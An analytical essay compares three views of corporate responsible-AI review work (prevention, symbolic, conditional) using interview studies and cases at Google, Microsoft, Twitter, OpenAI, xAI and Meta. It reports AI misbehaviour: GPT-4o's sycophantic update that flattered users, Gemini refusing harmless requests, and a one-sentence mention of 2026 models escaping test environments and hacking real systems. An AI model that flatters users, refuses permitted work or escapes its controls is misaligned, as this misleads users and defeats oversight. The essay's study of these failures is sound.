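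Waldman's clearest example is Google. In a 2011 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to get regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. The first assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and that its controls were working well enough. Waldman read the redacted version of the report and found that the evidence it cited was Google's own statements. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook also let an assessor rely entirely on documents from the company.

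Responsible-AI programmes use similar instruments, such as certification. Microsoft holds certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products that include Microsoft 365 Copilot. It presents certification as a way to show that an organisation follows responsible practices consistently. A customer can learn from such a certificate that the company has a process and follows it, but not how often the product gives bad advice.

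Critics of the symbolic view object that an empty procedure can later have real effects. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that managers' influence over the meaning of civil rights law "is not always detrimental". Waldman also accepts that a policy against discrimination can be a first step towards changing a company's culture. An employee may later cite such a policy to demand better treatment, even if the company wrote it for show.

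Some of the teams' work is also harder to fake than a complaint procedure. A filter that blocks nine out of ten requests for violent pictures does so even if the company installed it for publicity. The evidence may also be biased against the teams, because successes are less visible than failures. Metcalf and colleagues themselves point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

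Defenders of the symbolic view can answer that the company still chooses which harms get a filter. It has more reason to block images that would bring bad press than to change a chatbot that earns more when lonely users keep talking. Waldman thinks many privacy professionals work hard for consumers but are "pushing against a powerful tide".

This is a fair answer as long as some evidence could count against it. None could if its supporters treat every harmless product as a lucky exception and every improvement as publicity. To make the theory testable, they would have to accept that a company was doing more than trying to look responsible if it made an expensive change to a profitable product before anyone outside had complained.

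The comparison with civil rights is also limited because Edelman's process begins with a law, while the ethics owners of 2019 had few specific rules to follow. Nearly all of them said their jobs existed largely because of outside criticism. They had to satisfy journalists, customers and their own colleagues, who could not declare the company compliant. Where a law does require an impact assessment for AI, a regulator could repeat the judges' mistake by checking only that the document exists.

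### The conditional view

Removing the causes of symbolic compliance ought to reduce it. Kimberly Krawiec, writing about financial regulation in response to Edelman's book, identified three: ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of results, and professionals who interpret the law for companies. Responsible AI often has all three, but none is permanent. Legislators can write clearer rules, researchers can develop better measures, and companies can change what their own specialists are allowed to decide.

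In their review of the research, Deng and colleagues found that staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations, even though practices had become more regular in recent years. They similarly recommend that regulators put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". For example, a regulator might hold a bank responsible for how its lending model treats applicants, rather than just require it to complete an impact assessment.

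The reviewers also think rules can have an effect before they come into force. A company that expects a new requirement in two years has a reason to hire and train people now. The reviewers want tools designed and tested as part of a company's actual work, because a good test is of little use if nobody has the time to run it or the authority to act on it.

What a team achieves can depend heavily on its surroundings. In a hypothetical example, reviewers discover that a tool for ranking job applicants rejects many qualified older people. Fixing it would take a month and cost the company $2 million in lost sales. Managers estimate a 5% chance that the fault will become public, which would cost $10 million. The expected loss from ignoring the reviewers is $0.5 million (0.05 × $10 million), less than the cost of the fix, so the managers launch on financial grounds.

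Now suppose a new law lets rejected applicants see their scores and sue. The managers raise their estimates to a 20% chance of a $40 million cost, so the expected loss is now $8 million and the fix looks cheap. The reviewers' skill, their report and the harm to older applicants haven't changed, but the company would now have to pay for more of that harm.

The company could reach the same decision without a new law. It could let the reviewers withhold approval, which would make the managers' estimates matter less, or tie the managers' bonuses to how the tool treats different age groups. A large customer could also refuse to buy the tool without evidence that it was fair. The conditional view therefore focuses on who makes the decision, what the company rewards that person for, and who outside the company can penalize it.

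Outside pressure can also strengthen the insiders' position. One privacy chief told Waldman that clear requirements from the FTC or Congress would make it much easier to persuade executives, because the company would have no choice. Waldman's proposed remedies include independent audits, a right for individuals to sue, and judging executives by results, such as whether a product collects only the data it needs. Waldman's account therefore supports the symbolic view of what the teams achieve now and the conditional view of what they could achieve.

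But outside pressure helped to create symbolic compliance in the first place. Companies appointed diversity officers, for example, because of the Civil Rights Act. Under the European Union's data-protection law, a fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $2 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A fine that large gets executives' attention, but they may respond by spending money on documents that would satisfy an investigator.

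Supporters of the conditional view can reply that the effect depends on what regulators check. Companies will produce documents if regulators ask for them, but they have a reason to improve the product if regulators test it.

That is a good reply, but testing has its own problems. Companies can design a product to pass a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that cut their emissions only under test conditions. Regulators would also need a measure that people accept, and the ASSERT study of deception showed how much a defect rate can depend on the choice of judge. Substantive accountability should work best for harms that are fairly easy to define and count, such as a face-analysis system's errors on different groups. It will be much harder to apply to a chatbot that slowly makes some users dependent on it.

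The conditional view can also be hard to disprove, because a team's success can be explained by its having enough power and its failure by its having too little. To test the view, researchers have to identify the conditions before they look at the results. They could follow a company before and after it gave reviewers the right to stop a launch, or compare similar products in places with different laws. Deng and colleagues call for more studies that follow companies over time, which would help.

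### Four questions on which the views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations about what a researcher would find inside and outside these companies.

| Question | Prevention view | Symbolic view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviews change products? | Often, and usually before the public hears of a problem | Mostly in labels, wording and paperwork, and rarely at much cost | More often where reviewers can withhold approval than where they only advise |
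| Does the teams' authority last? | Yes, because they save the company from expensive mistakes | Only until they threaten an important product, though titles and forms may survive | It rises and falls with leadership, law and customers' demands |
| Does harm fall? | Yes, compared with similar products that had no such review | Very little, except for harms that embarrass the company | Mainly for harms that someone measures and the company has to pay for |
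| Can outsiders check? | Partly, and fuller access would confirm what companies report | They can see policies and counts of activity, but few results | Yes, where law or customers demand access, and teams do better there |

Much of what companies publish is consistent with all three views. A rising number of reviews could mean that the teams are preventing more harm, producing more paperwork, or responding to a new law. Evidence of a costly change is more useful, particularly if a dated record shows that reviewers asked for it before any public complaint. Such a case would be evidence against the symbolic view. The prevention view would be harder to defend if a company removed its reviewers after they objected to a profitable product but kept its published principles.

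The symbolic and conditional views are harder to separate, because both predict that a team with no power will achieve little. They differ about what happens when the team gains power. If a company gives its reviewers a veto, the conditional view predicts that more products will change. The symbolic view predicts that managers will get around the veto, perhaps by appointing more agreeable reviewers or classing fewer products as risky.

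The four questions can also have different answers. A review could greatly change a product without reducing harm if, for instance, users who met a new filter moved to a competitor without one. A team could prevent a serious harm this year and lose its authority the next. The answers may vary by type of harm too, since a company could be very good at blocking sexual images of children while doing almost nothing about emotional dependence.

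## Whether reviews change products

A review changes a product if its findings lead the company to alter, delay or cancel it. Outsiders can rarely confirm this, since they would need to know what the company had planned before the review. The timing of a change can help. If reviewers stopped something before anyone outside had complained, they probably made a difference, but a change that follows months of bad press might have happened without them.

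### Projects that committees refused or restricted

In September 2020, a financial firm was interested in having Google Cloud build an AI system to help it decide whom to lend money to. According to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), Google Cloud expected this kind of credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal, because the system would have to learn from past data and could therefore repeat old discrimination against people of colour and other groups. The committee also decided to refuse every deal related to creditworthiness until researchers had made progress on the problem.

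Of all the cases on the public record, this one is the hardest to explain on the symbolic view. Nobody outside Google had criticised the project, the company gave up business it wanted, and the public heard nothing about it for nearly a year. A company that only wants to look responsible has little reason to turn down business in private. Without the committee, Google Cloud would probably have taken the job.

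It is less clear whether borrowers benefited, because the firm may have found another supplier or kept using an older method with the same bias. The account comes from Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee. Turning down a possible deal is also easier than withdrawing a product that customers already use.

In 2020 a company-wide Google panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The panel's decision left in place an existing service, released in 2015, that sorted photos of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A Google Cloud committee put that service under review in 2021.

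Microsoft's reviewers approved, with conditions, the company's software for copying a person's voice from a short sample. The software might restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also help someone fake a politician's voice. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fully released it in February 2021 as Custom Neural Voice. The company must verify the speaker's consent, and a team with trained champions must approve each purchase. Microsoft (2022) also describes technical checks to ensure the speaker takes part in creating the voice.

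Without the review, Microsoft would presumably have sold the software sooner and to more customers. The restrictions did not ruin the product commercially, however, and AT&T used it to have Bugs Bunny talk to people in a shop. The panel seems to have reduced the danger with a moderate loss of business, although Microsoft gives no figures for attempted or successful misuse.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's ethics board of about 20 department leaders turned down a client that wanted a facial-recognition system to detect fevers and face coverings. The board decided that people could do these checks with less intrusion on privacy, because nobody would store the photos in an AI database. Reuters reports that IBM announced six months later that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service, so the refusal may have cost the company very little.

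### Changes that followed public criticism

Twitter began using software to crop photos for its timeline in 2018. The software gave each part of a picture a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there first, and centred the crop on the point with the highest score. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crop showed a lighter-skinned person instead of a darker-skinned one. Others complained that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads.

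Twitter had tested its image-cropping software for racial and gender bias before introducing it. According to the company's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces from different groups into one image and recorded which face got the higher score. They did this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no bias.

Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), they made 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups, using photographs of celebrities. An unbiased tool would choose each group half the time. Overall, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the software chose the white person over the Black person in 54% of comparisons and the woman over the man in 58%. The gap was widest between white women and Black men, where the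 software chose the white woman 63.5% of the time.

The first test may have found nothing because it was small. With 200 trials, chance alone can move the result by nearly 7 percentage points in either direction. A test of that size would detect a true rate of 54% only about one time in five, and a rate of 58% about six times in ten. The two tests also used different photographs, so the size of the preference may have differed.

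Yee and colleagues traced part of the problem to the decision to centre every crop on the single highest score. People in the same photo often have almost equal scores, so a tiny difference could leave somebody out of the picture, and everyone who posted that photo got the same crop. The software's preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers had it score each photo separately before comparing them. They speculate that the backgrounds contributed to the original preference, since most were dark and lighter skin may have stood out more against them.

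The researchers found no evidence for the complaint that the crops focused on women's bodies. About three crops in every 100 missed the head, for men and women alike, usually because they centered on something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers still recommended that Twitter drop this kind of cropping, since even a perfectly balanced version would stop people from deciding how to crop the photos they post.

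Twitter largely did so. It started testing uncropped photos in its phone apps in March 2021, and had given everyone the feature for photos of standard proportions by the time it published the study in May. But the company had already promised on 1 October 2020, while the study was still under way, to rely less on automatic cropping. So users' complaints probably caused the change, and the study mainly supplied better reasons for it. The employees deserve credit for publishing their code, along with results that contradicted the company's earlier test.

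Outsiders also found a fault in Microsoft's speech-to-text software. In March 2020 an academic study reported that such products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft admits its pre-release tests hadn't covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It hired a sociolinguist, set out to collect more recordings and later built the lessons into its Responsible AI Standard, but it doesn't say how much of the gap it closed.

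In June 2022, Microsoft withdrew features that customers were already using in its face-analysis service. These features guessed people's emotional state, gender and age from a photograph, and described their smile, hair and makeup. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that new customers could no longer get the features and that existing customers would lose them a year later. Microsoft's reasons included that experts don't agree on what emotions are and that the link between a facial expression and a feeling varies between regions and groups. Customers could also use the guesses to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft kept the features for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

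Microsoft presents the withdrawal as a result of the new Standard, which requires a system to be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. But Hill (2022) points out in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had been saying for years that companies shouldn't sell such tools, so the company might have given in to them anyway. Microsoft also decided to examine every other system that claims to detect emotions, whether or not it uses faces, which it didn't need to do to answer the critics of face analysis. This suggests that the internal staff contributed something to the decision.

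In these early cases, the decisions companies made before public criticism of a particular product all concerned something new, and they changed products already in use only after outsiders complained. Companies may well find it harder to withdraw a product than to turn down a new one, because customers may have built software on the existing product and withdrawing it suggests that the company was wrong to sell it. The pattern could also arise simply because critics can't complain about a product they have never seen.

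### Models held back in 2026

The most expensive decisions on record are recent and concern the most capable AI models. They fall mainly under frontier-safety work, but the reviewers use some of the same tests and safeguards as reviewers of ordinary products.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it calls critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this followed internal evaluations. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that used the model but didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out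 how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company says it significantly strengthened its protections because of this. The evaluations seem to have led to a delay and extra safeguards, but OpenAI still released a model with these abilities.

On 28 September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". Two days later, Google said it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

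Anthropic gave a more specific reason for a delay in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to catch harmful requests, fell short of the standard it thinks more capable models require. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), staff have six more weeks to improve the safeguards, and Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also limited employees' use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

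If Anthropic had not applied its standard, it would probably have released the model about six weeks earlier, with filters it considered too weak. Amodei calls the company's delays costly, which is believable because a lab loses sales when it holds back a model and research time when its own staff can't use it freely.

All these announcements came from the companies themselves, though, in a year when they had good reasons to look careful. Over the summer, models from several developers had escaped their test environments, and some had hacked into real systems. Amodei used the essay announcing Anthropic's delay to argue for government powers to pause training, and hoped the example would influence competitors. The safety reasons may be real, but outsiders can check only that a model hasn't been released, and a company might also delay a release because it lacks computing capacity or because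 the model isn't good enough yet.

### Faults that got through

Google's Gemini chatbot started making pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google switched the feature off about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. The developers had tuned the feature to show people of various ethnicities for requests like someone walking a dog, but they hadn't allowed for requests where that variety would be wrong, such as particular historical settings. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

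Both faults were side effects of attempts to prevent harm. A small set of test prompts about specific periods and groups would probably have revealed them. Raghavan doesn't say who reviewed the feature, whether any of them noticed the problem or who approved the launch. Reviewers may have missed the faults, or managers may have overruled reviewers who noticed them, and these two failures would need quite different remedies.

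OpenAI has been more open about its failure with GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in early 2025. An update that April made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before launch. The update had done well on most of its test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers, employees who talk to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

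None of the testers specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI launched despite a few people's unease because the metrics were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals in training, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users also relied partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well in it.

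The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users could have avoided several days of bad advice if the company had listened to its testers.

This is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped whenever testers felt uneasy might release very little. OpenAI later changed its rules so that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can now block a launch. It has also committed to acting on testers' impressions even when trials with users look good.

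Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people's posts on X, formerly Twitter. In July 2025 it wrote a series of antisemitic posts after a change to the software around the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the team blamed this change, an update that went live late on 7 July and was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

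According to xAI's full statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company normally tests a new model by itself and again after connecting it to Grok, with red teaming at the second stage. The update left the model unchanged but accidentally restored old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which in a hateful thread meant adding more hatred.

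To find the lines responsible, xAI experimented with removing parts of the instructions. It then tested its fix on simulated copies of the threads that had gone wrong. It could presumably have run similar tests before the update, and it doesn't explain why its usual procedure failed to catch the change. The company says it has since added more checks before release and improved its monitoring.

### Warnings and approvals at Meta

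Meta released chatbot companions in early 2024, and its safety staff objected to parts of the plan. That January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes these messages, which New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against the company.

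Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have sided with the safety staff on this point. One employee reported that he wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance, and to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers. But he also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative-AI group had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

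The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, so its accounts of his views are second-hand, and the attorney general chose the documents to support a case. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking and says that even these documents show Zuckerberg asking for protections for younger users. Still, employees wrote the messages to one another at the time, apparently without expecting them to be published, so they are better evidence of what happened inside a review than most of what companies publish.

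Reviewers can also approve harmful rules. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* describes an August 2025 Reuters investigation into more than 200 pages of Meta's rules for its chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the rules document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

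Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistakes that contradicted its own policies. The approvers either overlooked serious mistakes in a document meant to define acceptable behaviour or, if the passages were intentional, accepted them. Either way, the approval did not protect children, and an outsider who knew only that a chief ethicist had signed the rules would have been misled.

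In January 2026, Meta cut off teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version. By then *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters had reported on the chatbots, and members of Congress had protested. If Meta had accepted its staff's advice in 2024, parents could have turned the chatbots off almost two years earlier, though many might not have known to do so.

The contrast with Google gives the conditional view some support, because the committee at Google Cloud could vote a project down, while Meta's safety staff and OpenAI's testers could apparently only advise. But Meta's rulebook counts against any simple version of that view, because the people with the power to reject it approved it. Reuters also wrote about the committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM because they had stopped or restricted something, so its article was bound to feature reviewers with real power.

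### Successes that nobody sees

These cases show that reviews sometimes change products, but not how often. Users notice faults in a released product, and Grok's posts were public within hours, but a project that reviewers refuse never reaches users. The company may also keep the refusal quiet because it owes its client confidentiality or doesn't want to admit what its staff had proposed. Most changes, such as a safer default setting, are probably too small to interest a journalist.

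A well-known failure can include some successes. According to Raghavan, the developers of Gemini's image feature had also tuned it to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and Google didn't pause the feature over any of these. If the tuning prevented such pictures, the developers got no credit because attention was on the ones that went wrong.

A successful review can also look like a failure when it becomes public. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (February 2026) reported bad test results, but a company should want its tests to find such a problem before release. If Meta held the product back because of the results, the review worked.

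Some failures stay hidden too. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have known how badly its speech software served some Black speakers until academics measured it. A hiring tool might reject good applicants without anyone ever noticing, since each applicant sees only one decision.

The public record could therefore look the same for a company with good reviewers and one with mediocre reviewers. Suppose that two companies each plan 100 products with a serious fault:

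| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reviewers catch | 90 | 50 |
| Faults that reach users | 10 | 50 |
| Caught faults that the public hears about | 3 | 3 |
| Released faults that the public hears about | 4 | 4 |

Company B lets through five times as many faults as Company A, but a newspaper reader would know of three successes and four failures at each. This could easily happen if Company A makes chatbots for the public, whose mistakes spread quickly online, while Company B sells software that other businesses use where the public doesn't see it.

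Researchers would need a set of cases that somebody chose before knowing how they ended. More famous cases wouldn't help, because they would reach the public in the same selective way. Microsoft, for example, has described only a few of its sensitive-use reviews in detail. A random sample of 100 of the company's reviews, with each team's plan before the review and the product it released, would be better evidence of how often reviews change products than all the cases above.

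## Whether the teams have lasting authority

A responsible-AI team has authority if it can make a product group do something the group would rather not do, such as postpone a launch. Its authority is lasting if it can still do this under a new chief executive, in a bad year for profits or during a dispute over an important product. The Google Cloud committee that turned down the credit-scoring project in October 2020 had authority at the time, but one vote against a new deal can't show whether it could also have stopped a product that was already making money.

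Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who do this work. Researchers promise them anonymity, so they can be franker than companies are in their own reports, but readers usually can't tell which company they are describing or hear its side.

### How often the work loses out

Deng and colleagues found the same complaint in more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed: companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. The complaint appears in the earliest papers, from 2019, and was still appearing in 2025. Teams are short of staff, and designers, user researchers and policy specialists often lack job security. Staff have to fit their tests into product groups' schedules, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Leaders often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups have the most trouble, because many are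 struggling to survive and have no dedicated team.

The review also describes progress. In recent studies, some companies had set up steering committees, and others had replaced voluntary guidelines with mandatory checklists and internal audits, which are harder for a product manager to ignore. But formal review boards were still fairly rare, and many lacked clear authority or resources.

The number of papers that report a problem is only a rough guide to how common it is. Besides the interview studies, the review covers 28 surveys and 26 workshop studies, with some overlap. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, and different researchers may have recruited from the same few large companies. People also tend to remember the arguments they lost, so an employee who won most disputes might still spend most of an interview on the losses.

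Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which could bias them in the industry's favor, but their main finding is critical of it. About two-thirds of the papers appeared in 2023 or later, but most don't focus on generative AI. Deng and colleagues also call for more research inside frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism may therefore not apply in the same way to the labs that held back models in 2026.

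### Finding a problem without the power to fix it

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. These employees had a good deal of control over finding and measuring problems but much less over whether the problems were fixed. Measuring a problem takes little effort from a product group, while fixing it may delay the launch or make a feature less profitable. One team got its fairness measure built into the software that its company used to compare versions of a product. Engineers could then see the measure, but an employee said that getting them to act on it was a separate problem.

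An applied scientist recalled that, for one major launch, the ethics team was told it had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so an outsider who read them would have overestimated how much the team could do.

Staff without authority have to rely on persuasion, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that two arguments worked best: that a regulator might object, and that the product would be better. They call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. The arguments suit a speech tool that misunderstands some accents, because the product works badly for customers who have them. They help little when a chatbot works as planned and makes lonely users dependent on it, unless a law covers the case.

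Some employees seemed content with this role. They thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers should weigh it against cost and usefulness. This division of labour is reasonable if companies hold managers responsible for harm as well as for meeting the launch date, but companies mostly judge them on the launch.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues heard much the same from 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One person avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product. Another had interned at a company that made money from user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that met this standard. Nobody had to prove that slowing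 it down would lose the company more, so the product stayed as it was.

A product group can also avoid an advisory team by never consulting it. Academics had publicly criticised one company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed its fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and such problems rarely came up.

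Late reviews weaken a team further because changes cost more by then. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was finished. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defending engineers win, to avoid trouble later.

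In another exercise, testers of weather-forecasting software found that they could switch off the sensors connected to its AI system. The flaw was in the basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. Leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop the attacks. Red teams were also often small and junior. One government project had six junior testers against 17 senior engineers.

Only six of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were in-house staff at technology companies, and practices elsewhere may differ. Their accounts still suggest that activity counts can mislead, because a company could list an exercise as completed even if a manager had told the testers to go easy.

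These jobs were less secure a few years earlier. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered on top of their normal jobs. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to launch. One interviewee said that raising the subject led to the question "Whose job is this?"

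By 2023, most of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had full-time posts, and some companies reviewed a product at several points before release. The two groups came from different companies, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the trend towards dedicated roles that Deng and colleagues describe. It had become clearer who was responsible for the work, but their authority to make decisions had changed less.

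### Boards that can stop a system

Some organisations do give reviewers a vote. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight of them had a board that reviewed algorithms, and five of those boards could stop a system:

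| Sector | Review boards | Boards that could stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 3 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 |
| Technology | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 1 | 0 |

Banks and health organisations were checking risky decisions long before they used modern AI. In finance, model risk officers already reviewed the statistical models the business relied on, so AI review could become part of their work. Ten of the 17 interviewees said that a good fit with existing controls helped a programme succeed, and fewer named any other factor. Developers in these sectors also expect to wait for approval. A complex case at one financial company took between two weeks and a month, and a full approval at one health organisation could take over a year.

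Eight boards are too few to establish a pattern across industries, and Hadley and colleagues deliberately chose people who were likely to take part in responsible-AI work. The researchers also didn't test whether boards with a vote prevented more harm. The boards mostly counted reviews, approvals or overdue repairs, and nobody could say what number would count as success. One interviewee suggested measuring success by a good reputation and an absence of lawsuits, but both could just as easily result from luck.

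Deng and colleagues also describe a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which regulated companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. A board that can reject a lending model still depends on the quality of the tests it sees, and it might approve a discriminatory model if an untrained analyst ran the wrong test.

A board also can't stop a system it doesn't know about. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem at an unnamed multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Five of the nine co-authors work for the luxury group LVMH, and the others are at Stanford. Over a year from June 2024, the researchers interviewed staff and read internal documents about selected AI systems, such as product recommendation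 and sales forecasting tools.

The company's responsible-AI charter applied to every unit, but the company was still working out how to check whether units followed it. Much of the central guidance was advisory, and its influence depended on personal relationships and on whether a unit had an active champion. High-risk projects often had no single route for raising a concern. Units might also handle incidents without telling each other, so one brand could fix a fault in its recommendation tool while another kept using a tool with the same fault.

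Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose that companies set a few minimum requirements for every unit, provide tools centrally, and let units decide the rest. They advise companies to put "visibility over control", so that the central team at least knows where units use AI and who evaluates it. That is a sensible start, but a team that can see every project can still only advise if it has no power to stop one. Company staff chose which systems to examine, and the researchers had no access to code and didn't test the systems, so the study is better evidence about the organisation than about its products.

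### Layoffs and reorganisations

Even a team with influence can disappear. Ahlawat and colleagues included people who had worked in the field at any time in the previous three years, partly because layoffs had been common. Several of their participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. One said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". At another participant's company, a senior ethics employee lost their full-time job, and the company informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work.

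Managers can see a responsible-AI team's salaries much more easily than the money it saves by preventing expensive mistakes, so a team could do its job well and still look like a waste of money. Companies might therefore cut these teams, although the prevention view predicts that they will keep them for the savings. One person Hadley and colleagues interviewed said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to go, because they scored badly on measures designed for people who write code.

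A company that lays off its responsible-AI team may want to get rid of its critics, but it may also be cutting every group that brings in no revenue, or moving the reviews to another department. An outsider can't tell which from the company's promise that it remains committed to responsible AI, and would need to know whether the reviews continued, who did them, and whether those people could still delay a launch.

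Reorganisations can weaken a team even if nobody is dismissed. The intern who had to prove the cost of harmful activity had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Ethics staff who rely on persuasion may spend months getting to know a product manager who is then reassigned. If they had a formal right to withhold approval, it would still apply to the next manager.

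Objecting can also put a person's career at risk. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as an example of what could happen, especially to people from marginalised groups. One man, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to be the one who had to raise the alarm about a launch and saw no protection for anyone who did. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may be missing those with the most to lose, although people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

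Some companies have expanded their testing. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out far more operations in 2025 than in 2024, and Google has added a team to test advanced agents. The companies are doing more work, and may have added staff, but they can do both without giving reviewers any more say over a launch.

Ahlawat and colleagues found better evidence of growing authority. At one company, a release review began as an optional service, and staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get product groups to take part. It later became mandatory with support from company leaders. Where reviews like this existed, product groups came to expect them, as they did privacy and security checks. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before release. At some companies, senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a product group had cherry-picked its data. A team's authority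 can therefore grow as well as shrink, and either way it depends heavily on a few executives who may leave.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Until 2025, people at Meta reviewed almost all new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of toxic content. They had to approve a feature before it could go out to billions of users. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*).

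Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. The team itself then checks that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but the team can ask for it, and a project with new kinds of risk may get it. Microsoft also uses software to assign requirements, but its experts then advise on the case.

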